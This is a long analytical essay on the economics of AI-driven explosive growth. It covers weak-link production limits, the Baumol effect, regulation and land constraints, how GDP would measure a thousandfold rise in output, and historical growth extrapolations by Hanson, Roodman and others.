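An essential input that expands slowly and is hard to replace could hold back the whole economy. Economists call such an input a weak link. Most of their research on weak links concerns human work in an economy where machines do nearly everything else.

### When people still do 5% of the work

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Here it measures how well extra output from one task makes up for a shortage in another. The constant-elasticity formula combines human and machine tasks like this:

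Y = (h × H^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−h) × M^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

H is what people produce on the tasks that still need them, M is what machines produce on all the others, and h is the human tasks' share of total costs at the start. Y, H and M all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (h/H + (1−h)/M)

Suppose humans still do 5% of tasks, so h is 0.05. A hundredfold rise in machine output then raises total output 17-fold, and a thousandfold rise raises it 19.6-fold. However large M becomes, h/H stays at 0.05, so total output can never rise more than 20-fold.

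This assumes that the people whose work machines took over do nothing else. If people did all the work at the start and everyone moves to the remaining 5% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers, so H rises to 20 and the ceiling to 400. In an economy like today's, where labour earns about 60% of income, those tasks would get only 12 times as many workers, so the ceiling would be 240.

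For the ceiling to reach 1,000, the human share has to fall to 0.1% if workers stay put, or to about 3.2% if they all move. Getting close to the ceiling also takes a very large increase in machine output. If all workers move, machine output would have to rise 9,700-fold for total output to rise a thousandfold with a human share of 3%, or 1,100-fold with a share of 1%.

The results depend heavily on σ, as the table shows.

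| σ | Ceiling with 5% human tasks, workers stay put | Ceiling if all workers move | Largest human share that allows a thousandfold rise (stay put / all move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 | None / 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 0.00001% / 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 0.1% / 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 | 10% / 18% |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling | Any share below 100% |

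*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines typically find about 0.5, but that figure includes firms' ability to automate more tasks, and the elasticity should be lower when the set of automated tasks is fixed. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one. GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.6.

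The ceilings are large extrapolations, because none of these estimates comes from an economy whose machine output rose a thousandfold while its human work stayed the same. The formula also holds the list of tasks fixed, but a real economy can drop some of them. Binder's mine without miners, for example, needs no canteen or payroll department.

### Why slow tasks become expensive

As machine output grows, it gets cheaper, and a rising share of spending goes to the tasks that machines can't do. Economists call this shift the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. In the example with σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, a thousandfold rise in machine output raises the human tasks' share of costs from 5% to 98%. Further improvements in machines become less and less useful as machines' share of costs falls, in this case to 2%.

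Computers have already followed this pattern to some extent. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as the formula predicts when σ is below 1.

The effect limits how much AI could add to output if it became infinitely productive at some tasks and didn't change the rest. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all human work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only 18%.

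That last figure applies if the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the other half of human work and were equally good at it, the same formula would give a rise of 48%.

### Seventy years of replacing slow links

Jones and Tonetti explain how automation has produced much growth despite weak links. They use growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes, on American business data from 1950 to 2023. They focus on total factor productivity, the part of output that larger amounts of capital and labour don't explain. It grew by 1.2% a year.

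In this model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The gain comes after the switch, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. There is no immediate gain because the two cost the same at first. Across the private business sector, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their own tasks. Multiplying this by capital's average share of income, 35%, gives about 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, enough to explain all of the sector's productivity growth.

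To test how much the spread of automation mattered, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the productivity growth disappears. Machines become so cheap at the old tasks that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and further improvements add little to growth.

The weakest part of this evidence is the estimate of how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. By this measure, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation spread half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The general mechanism is plausible, but the data don't establish its size very firmly.

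### How slowly could growth explode?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern seen across the whole business sector, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

In the faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines eventually take over every task, output grows a thousandfold in a year and then becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

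In the slower simulation, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether the last tasks are ever automated. The historical data therefore can't show which long-run path the economy is on.

The contrast between the two simulations comes from a measure of feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

feedback ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate / (1−σ)) / current growth rate

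The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. The result is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or slightly below 1, for the business sector and about 2 for computers. A σ of 0.5 would raise the business figure to 1.3. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which used 0.5, growth accelerates without limit if every task is automated, but output in 2040 is only 4% above its old trend. So σ can determine whether growth ever explodes, but even if it does, the explosion may not come soon.

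Updated figures in the slides for Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) put growth at 13% by 2040 in the faster simulation. Jones's example of a slow last step is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless cars. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones assumes. Both forecasts are for an economy still approaching full automation.

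### Where does 15% growth come from?

Korinek, Jones and three co-authors get much faster growth by 2030 from a similar model. They compare three scenarios, without saying how likely each is, in a paper published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human tasks that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
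| Productivity on those tasks compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

In the extreme scenario, AI's share of tasks rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030. Just under half of the 15.4% growth comes from higher productivity. Most of the rest comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Faster research adds little, as the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. This is partly because new ideas take decades to build up and partly because research still depends on physical work.

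The Baumol effect appears in wages. Work that AI can't do becomes scarce and valuable, so pay in manual and interpersonal jobs is 34% higher than it would be without AI, while pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower.

Most of this growth is a one-time gain spread over a few years. It depends on AI taking over more tasks each year, and in this model AI can only do cognitive work, which makes up 62% of human work. If AI did all of that work with unlimited productivity, every displaced worker moved to a physical job, and machines for the tasks already automated were also unlimited, output could rise at most about 12-fold by the same formula, unless there were more workers or they became more productive.

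Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is one reason they stop at 2030. Their extreme scenario therefore gives little indication of how fast a fully automated economy could grow.

### If machines can do everything

Under full automation, machines do every task, so no human task can be a weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's model, production then becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model, and rising machine productivity makes growth explode. Jones concludes that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains but doesn't rule them out.

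Production could also grow a lot under near-complete automation before human work limited it. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. This is the cautious case in the table, which assumes that tasks are needed in fixed proportions and that all the freed workers move. Binder expects people to find ways to automate the last tasks by the time production has grown that much.

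If output doubles every year, that leaves a little over four years to automate them. If output grows a thousandfold a year, it leaves about five months, which is also a short time to retrain most of the workforce, especially if the last tasks need rare skills. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does far less, 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030 because moving to other kinds of work takes time.

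Binder's stronger argument is that many human tasks aren't needed to make machines. An economy that produces steel, robots and power stations can expand whether or not AI can replace lawyers and babysitters. So a task that people still do limits the growth of machine production only if factories, mines or construction sites need it.

### What would stay scarce?

Some inputs could remain scarce even if machines could do every task. A scarce input may reduce output by a constant proportion without slowing its growth, or it may lower the growth rate, so that the proportion of output lost increases every year.

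A permanent weak link eventually limits both the level of output and its growth rate. In the earlier example, the human share and σ determine the ceiling on output, while the slow input's growth determines how fast that ceiling rises. If the human workforce grows by 1% a year, total output eventually grows by 1% a year too, whether the original ceiling was 20 or 400.

Legal permission is a good example because its effects vary so much from rule to rule. Full automation means that machines can do all the work, but a law may still forbid them to do it or require a person to sign. The next table starts with an automated economy that would grow at a continuous rate of 0.6 per year, roughly Binder's figure for existing methods, and assumes that nothing wears out.

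| Rule | Growth rate (per year) | Capital after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.60 | 403 times the start |
| One year's delay, then no restrictions | 0.60 after the first year | 221 times |
| Safety rules that make every machine 20% dearer | 0.50 | 148 times |
| A year's wait for every new machine | 0.40 | 55 times |
| The same number of permits every year | Falls from 0.60 to 0.09 | 7 times |

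The single delay lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. The last rule, under which an office never approves more factories in a year than it did in its first, is the most restrictive. It allows as much building in the first year as the economy would start out doing anyway, but percentage growth then falls towards zero.

At higher speeds, approval times would matter even more, because they add to the production lag. Machines could prepare and check applications in minutes, but they couldn't shorten a public consultation whose length is set by law.

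Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but generally only with lasting global coordination. Binder expects construction to move to whichever state or country allows it. At thousandfold growth, a permissive country with 1% of world output could match the output of the rest of the world in about eight months, but it would need enough land and energy of its own, and other governments would have time to respond. A weaker rule adopted nearly everywhere also seems easier to sustain than a ban, and delaying each generation by a few months would be enough to prevent thousandfold growth with any technology now in use.

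A shortage of land is harder to get around by moving elsewhere. Suppose land accounts for 5% of costs, its supply is fixed and nobody finds better ways to use it. With σ at 0.5, output can rise at most 20-fold, just as with human tasks. With σ at 1, output has no ceiling, but a thousandfold increase takes about 1,440 times as much capital instead of 1,000 times, and the growth rate ends about 30% lower than it started.

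How well people can economise on land determines which case is closer to the truth. Factories can have more floors, and some can float at sea. If each hectare supported 50 times as much production, the ceiling in the first case would rise from 20-fold to 1,000-fold. Saving land is harder with solar power, since stacking panels doesn't collect more sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly complain that arguments from fixed resources often leave out how much growth those resources would allow. For land, the limit could be anywhere from 20-fold to well over a thousandfold, depending on an elasticity that nobody has measured at such a scale.

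Experiments that take a fixed time limit how fast technology can raise the growth rate, but they don't reduce what existing factories produce. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, including 5 weeks of waiting for a material to age. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 5 weeks, so research would be 20 times as fast. Technology that now improves by 2% a year would then improve at a continuous rate of about 40% a year. At that rate, the 11.5-fold rise in capital productivity needed for thousandfold annual growth would take about six years, even if ideas didn't get harder to find.

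Finally, some goods are valuable because people make them. Jones and Tonetti list teaching a kindergarten class and playing professional sport among the tasks likely to stay human for decades. A robot might eventually teach as well as a person, but a football match between robots is a different product from one between people, however well the robots play. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who raise this objection underestimate how flexibly AI could replace human work. Their reply is more convincing for most services than for sport or live music, where audiences pay partly for the performer.

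These goods could take up most of people's spending in a rich automated economy because of the Baumol effect. But they would hardly slow the production of machines, because robot factories don't need concerts and concerts use very little steel. Physical output could therefore keep multiplying while the supply of live music barely grew. Whether GDP rose as fast would depend on how much weight statisticians gave to physical output and to live music.

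## Would a thousandfold rise in output show up in GDP?

Statisticians weight each good by its share of spending. If cars take 5% of spending and concerts 1%, a 10% rise in car production adds 0.5% to real GDP, and a 10% rise in the number of concerts adds 0.1%. In general,

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Prices and spending keep changing, so statisticians update the shares every period and multiply the growth of successive periods together. Economists call the result chained GDP.

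Until 1996, the United States valued every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) shows how much measured growth depends on the choice of year. American output grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, but by 37.4% at 1970 prices. Production tends to grow fastest for goods that are getting cheaper, such as computers, and old prices value each new computer at far more than it sells for.

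### If only manufacturing grows a thousandfold

If manufactured goods stay at 20% of spending while their output rises a thousandfold in a year, and the output of everything else stays the same, GDP rises about fourfold. Manufacturing grows at a continuous rate of 6.9 per year, so GDP grows at 0.2 × 6.9, or 1.38, and e^1.38 is about 4. For GDP to rise a thousandfold at the same share, manufacturing output would have to rise by a factor of 10¹⁵.

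The share stays constant only if prices fall as fast as output rises. If they fall faster, the share shrinks, as in the Baumol effect. The table shows how much this matters. This report's calculations use the same constant-elasticity formula as for human and machine tasks earlier, but the elasticity σ now measures how readily buyers accept manufactured goods in place of other things.

| σ | Manufacturing's share of spending afterwards | GDP multiplies by |
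|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025% | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 22 |

Official statistics could differ greatly from these figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, calculates growth at both the earlier and the later period's prices, multiplies the two results and takes the square root, according to its *Estimating Methods*. In the constant-share example, comparing the start of the year directly with the end gives a 201-fold rise at the old prices and a 1.25-fold rise at the new ones, which combine to 16-fold. Quarterly comparisons give 5.3-fold and monthly ones 4.1-fold, so statisticians would need new price data at least every month.

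*What do GDP growth curves really mean* argues that real GDP growth mostly tracks goods that technology hasn't revolutionised, because the others become too cheap to matter. This is true if all output is valued at the final prices, which give the 1.25-fold rise. Chained GDP gives more weight to growth in manufactured goods, because it weights each increase by their share of GDP at the time.

### Fast automation with slow GDP growth

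The AK model has only one good, so a thousandfold rise in output is a thousandfold rise in GDP. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that when there are many goods, GDP growth can be almost unrelated to output growth, so we can predict little about GDP growth after full automation from theory alone.

Real GDP is a consistent measure of prosperity if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide spending between goods in the same proportions however rich they become. Real tastes are not homothetic, since a starving person spends a much larger share on food than a billionaire does.

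In one of Trammell's examples, people consume only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have so much food that more of it adds little, so they spend more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented quartets, even though people have the same amount of food and also have music. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further, even though people would have the same amount of food as if quartets had never been invented.

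Real GDP depends on the order of events as well as on where the economy ends up. In an interview for Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Trammell imagines a second America that matches the real one in 1950 and again in 2025, but gets the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Even if measured perfectly, GDP growth over the 75 years could differ between the two. Trammell concludes that real GDP isn't really a quantity. The interviewer would still call it one, comparing it to work in physics, which also depends on the path taken.

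The slow goods in these examples aren't weak links in production, because machines could make all of them. They might grow slowly just because they are new. If a fixed number of researchers can improve one good by 5% a year, they can improve five goods by only 1% each. Producers also learn by making things, so they learn slowly when a good is still expensive and they make few units of it.

### Every good explodes, but GDP doesn't

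Trammell's most extreme model has an endless series of goods. The enjoyment a person gets from x units of any one good is 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1, and total enjoyment is the sum over all goods. Someone with plenty of every old good can therefore always gain from a new one. Technology makes each good cheaper until, on a set date, it becomes free. These dates are evenly spaced, and a good that will be free in i years costs i.

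People take unlimited amounts of goods that are already free. They spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within the next year, and buy −ln(i) units of each. The table uses Trammell's formulas to track one good through the last months before it becomes free.

| Years until the good is free | Units bought | Weight in GDP | Growth rate of quantity (per year) | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
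| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 22 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 145 | 4 |

Each good's growth rate rises without limit, but its weight in GDP shrinks just as fast. The mix of newer and older goods on sale stays the same, so GDP grows at a constant rate of 4 per year. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

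The model is proof that GDP can grow steadily while output of every good grows explosively, but it doesn't show that GDP growth would be slow. A growth rate of 4 per year multiplies GDP by 55 each year, and the rate depends on how quickly goods become free. If they became free at a hundredth of the speed, GDP would grow by about 4% a year. If automation made this happen 1.7 times as fast, GDP would grow a thousandfold each year. GDP growth is steady because goods become free at evenly spaced dates, and it would speed up if automation brought those dates closer and closer together.

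GDP can also grow steadily while the output behind it grows much more slowly. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) describes an economy in which a constant number of new goods appears each year. Measured GDP grows steadily there, although none of the quantity, quality or variety of goods grows exponentially.

### Do people run out of things to want?

The most important assumption here is that enjoyment of any one good has a ceiling. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell illustrates it with the example of the Golden Horde, a Mongol state whose people used horses for transport, milk and leather. If horses were all they could consume, more horses would make them better off, but perhaps no number of horses would make their lives as good as a middle-class American's today. Yet with enough horses, they would count as richer on any index that doubles when all quantities double.

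This pattern has some historical support. Trammell cites evidence that major categories of goods took a growing share of GDP as they became more abundant, then a shrinking share once people had nearly enough. This is why food has a small share today. But Trammell said in the interview that he had no quantitative picture of this rise and fall, and nobody can observe what people would buy if they were hundreds of times richer.

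Saturation seems unlikely to be a serious problem for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that leaves out things that cheap production would make newly affordable, such as custom-built mansions. A thousandfold increase goes far beyond this. Trammell points out that even 25 years of 30% growth would raise GDP by nearly three orders of magnitude, and says he has no idea how people would then choose between more of the same and more variety.

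If everything is automated, he thinks there is a 50% chance that GDP growth will peak at between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it will peak lower. Thousandfold annual growth is well inside that range, at about 33,000 times today's percentage rate. He also sees a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, will permanently hold GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Combining these estimates puts his median at about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year.

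Trammell still considers machines that copy themselves rapidly a strong argument for fast growth, and he doesn't treat the new-goods argument as a reason to expect little change. He told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if GDP growth stayed as low as today's indefinitely. He finds it more plausible that GDP growth could look modest for a while in a world that was already changing dramatically.

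### Counting machines instead of dollars

Binder avoids the problem by measuring physical output without converting it to GDP. The conversion would require prices, which an industrial explosion would disrupt because goods get exponentially cheaper when machines make everything, including more machines. He also thinks physical quantities matter more than GDP for military power, human employment and material abundance. A country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year could build four times as many drones as its rival, whatever the drones cost.

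Adding up physical output still requires weights, because tonnes of steel and numbers of robots have no common unit. The choice of weights doesn't affect the self-reproduction rate, which describes an economy that expands without changing its proportions. If steel, robots and power stations all rise a thousandfold, total output rises a thousandfold under any set of weights. But the weights matter when industries grow at different speeds, as they would in the first years after automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* therefore gives no single date at which the economy doubles, and tracks energy production instead. For the same reason, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* warns against taking the dollar shares of its fast-growing economy too literally.

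### When most of the output is machines

The examples with string quartets and free books cover only goods that people consume. GDP also includes investment, so a new robot counts when its owner buys it, even if it only makes other robots. In an economy that spends most of its income on machines and factories, GDP would follow their output fairly closely.

Suppose the output of investment goods rises a thousandfold in a year while consumption stays the same. The table shows how much GDP rises for different constant shares of spending on investment goods, calculated as in the manufacturing example.

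| Share of spending on investment goods | GDP multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 32 |
| 80% | 250 |
| 99% | 930 |

Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers at first, pushing up the prices of physical goods. That would give machines more weight in GDP just as their output rose rapidly. Without those price rises, the early stages of an industrial explosion might have little effect on GDP, because private investment now makes up about 18% of it in the United States.

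In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader asked who would want to buy a car every other day. The reader argued that production today exists because some person eventually wants the product, so output should grow no faster than people's wants. Another commenter replied that factories on an alien planet could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted anything from them. The first reader objected that this assumes people have lost control. The other commenter then suggested arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology or religion, arguing that these have no natural limit. The first reader considered these special cases, far from a normal extension of today's economy.

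Ordinary consumers probably wouldn't want a thousand times as many cars, but this need not limit demand within a single year, because investors buy machines for what they will produce later. If investors came to expect no demand for the eventual products, machines would lose their value and investment would fall as a share of spending. An arms race could postpone that for a long time, since a government's demand for weapons depends on how many its rival has.

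### Which yardstick answers the question?

The best measure for judging whether thousandfold annual growth is physically possible is the stock of working machines and factories, together with what they produce. The self-reproduction rate describes both. The stock alone could mislead, since idle factories would count as much as busy ones.

Energy use is a useful check because physicists can measure it in one unit, but it would understate growth if production became more energy-efficient. If each product needed a tenth of the energy, a thousandfold rise in output would appear as a hundredfold rise in energy use. Trammell recommends using energy to measure how quickly civilisation is using up the resources of the universe, which is a different question from how fast output is growing.

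Consumption measures what households receive, and it could stay flat in a year when output grows a thousandfold. In Binder's transition model, people who save 60–80% of output consume less at first than people who save little, but overtake them within a few years.

None of these measures shows how much better off people are. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose estimating this from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. At the current American value of $13.7 million, a typical person would pay about $1,370 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk. People pay more when their lives are better, but also when an extra dollar matters less to them, so the method corrects for the second effect:

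growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a life + impatience − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024 this gives 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year, a roughly sevenfold improvement. The usual method, which assumes that enjoyment of consumption has a fixed ceiling, gives about a twofold improvement. But changing the interest rate by one percentage point turns the new estimate from sevenfold into threefold or sixteenfold.

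Different versions of the thousandfold claim therefore need different evidence:

| What rises a thousandfold | Quantity or value? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, factories and their output | Quantity | Capital that copies itself at a rate of 6.9 per year |
| Energy use | Quantity | A power supply that grows as fast |
| Output at the starting year's prices | Quantities at outdated values | Enormous growth in a few goods is enough |
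| Chained GDP | Quantities at current values | Fast growth in the goods that take most of the spending |
| Wellbeing | Value | Improvements that people still care about when they are very rich |

Output valued at old prices is the easiest measure to raise and the least informative. In Trammell's example, an ocean turns into orange juice. Output at last year's prices would rise enormously, but the only practical effect would be free orange juice for people at the beach.

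Binder's calculations are about quantities. Erdil and Besiroglu, and others who predict explosive GDP growth, also start from quantities in their models, then convert them to value by assuming a single good or fixed tastes. A thousandfold rise in GDP therefore requires everything that a thousandfold rise in machines does, plus a reason for people or governments to keep spending most of their income on whatever is growing that fast.

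## Do past growth and present data support the extrapolation?

Ten thousand years ago, the world economy took roughly 3,000 years to double, about a hundred times as long as it takes now. If growth has sped up that much before, it might do so again. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher David Roodman have extrapolated this history. Hanson divides it into a few long phases of steady growth, with a jump in the growth rate between phases, while Roodman fits a single curve that steepens throughout.

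### Hanson's growth phases

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. In Hanson's preferred fit, three phases of exponential growth match the series with an average error of 1.7%. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier phase. The last column is calculated here from his doubling times.

| Phase | Doubling time | Times faster than the phase before |
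|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

If the next phase is faster than industry by one of these three factors, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To grow a thousandfold in a year, the economy needs to double only every 5.2 weeks. Even at the slowest of these rates, doubling every 2.3 weeks, it would grow about seven-millionfold in a year.

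This prediction rests on three ratios, one of which compares an economy with the size of animals' brains. It also depends on how Hanson combines the phases. When he adds them together, he needs an extra phase between farming and industry, and the industrial phase doubles every 15 years. The next doubling time could then be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The average error is 1.8%, almost the same as before, so the data give little basis for choosing between fits whose predictions range from 19% to trillionfold growth in a year.

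In an earlier version of the same extrapolation, which Hanson cites in another paper, the economy starts doubling every one to two years around 2025. The abstract of a later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase.

Growth since 2000 is a fairer test. Hanson's preferred fit implies that output would multiply by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, and the simpler one implies 2.4 (both calculated here), but output actually doubled. The simpler fit did better on older data. Hanson found that, when fitted only to figures up to 1900, it predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, and the real figure was 37-fold.

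### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits the hyperbolic growth equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can change the path of later output. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he estimates ε at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years.

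Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because real innovations take time to spread. On his fitted curve, the first year of thousandfold growth starts with output already at 400 times its 2019 level, about a year and a week before the curve reaches infinity (calculated here from his figures). Every hyperbolic equation produces such a year, so fitting one to the historical data only determines when that year occurs.

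The curve also fits the last two centuries rather badly. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given year and compared its predictions with later output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. The curve that ends in 2047 implies growth of about 6.4% in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026, compared with actual growth of roughly 3%.

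Earlier curves of this kind have done worse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit implied infinite output in 2004, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus ten years.

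Both historical arguments also rely on very uncertain ancient data. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, a guess of 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 each. Estimates of output before about 1800 are mostly estimates of population. Davidson notes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1500, in which case there was no gradual acceleration for a curve to fit. Hanson, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

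### Can automation restore the old feedback?

Davidson attributes the long acceleration to feedback between population and ideas. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas for better farming. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, so new ideas made people richer instead of more numerous. This ended the feedback, and income per person in the leading countries has grown at a fairly constant rate since 1900.

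The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this account by comparing five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120, though larger regions may also have had more useful plants and animals. Most papers on long-run growth instead emphasise a single change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

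Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop, with AI systems multiplying instead of people. If so, steady growth since 1900 is not evidence against a future acceleration, because the feedback was missing during that period. This is a good reply to people who extrapolate 3% growth indefinitely. It also weakens Roodman's date, since a curve fitted to human population growth can't predict when machines will take over this role from people.

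In 2021 Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would drive growth of 30% a year this century. This combined a chance of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time with a chance of over one third that it would then cause such growth. The estimate for human-level AI now looks low. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites a median forecast of about 2028 for artificial general intelligence, from the prediction site Metaculus.

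A restored feedback loop could still run at almost any speed. Its speed would depend on how quickly machines could copy themselves, rather than on how quickly people could raise children as it did in the past, and no historical series measures how quickly machines could do this.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson's 2001 model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from economic assumptions instead of past growth phases, and gives a much lower rate. Its growth formula is

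g = (a + w × n + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the rate at which general technology improves (1% a year), n is human population growth (1.5% a year) and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (0.35 per year, which halves their price every two years). The exponents w, k and m measure how strongly output responds to human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets them to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3% a year.

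When computers can do all human work, labour's exponent is added to theirs, so w falls to 0 and m rises to 0.27. Growth becomes (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23, or about 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. For thousandfold annual growth, the price of computers would have to halve every six weeks.

Hanson calls these settings conservative. The exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71%, whereas economists usually assume that output doubles too. He chose this sum to keep growth steady. The next table, calculated for this report, shows the effect of raising all three exponents together while lowering a to keep growth before machine intelligence at 4.3%.

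| Exponents compared with Hanson's | Doubling all inputs raises output by | Growth rate (per year) | Output multiplies in a year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 71% | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 20% higher | 90% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 27.6% higher | 98% | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 30% higher | 100% | Keeps rising | – |

A small change to a number that nobody knows precisely can therefore make the model produce thousandfold growth too. The model also assumes that new capital is productive immediately and never wears out, which makes growth too fast at the high end. Its advantage over the historical extrapolations is that readers can see which assumptions produce the answer and dispute them one by one.

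### Nordhaus's six tests

Present data might at least show whether growth has begun to accelerate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) proposed six signs of a coming "singularity", a rapid rise in growth driven by computing and AI. He concluded that it was not near. For example, productivity growth was slowing, but it should have been rising if a singularity were close. *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

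The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the six tests and adds others.

| Nordhaus's test | Does Stanford use it? |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | No, timely estimates are hard to produce |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | No, the ratio could move either way |
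| Computing and software make up more of the capital | Yes |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded in official accounts | No, it is hard to measure |

Stanford's doubt about Nordhaus's fourth test is relevant to thousandfold annual growth. The test is whether the ratio of capital to output is rising, but growth that fast would need far more output from each dollar of capital, so the ratio would have to fall.

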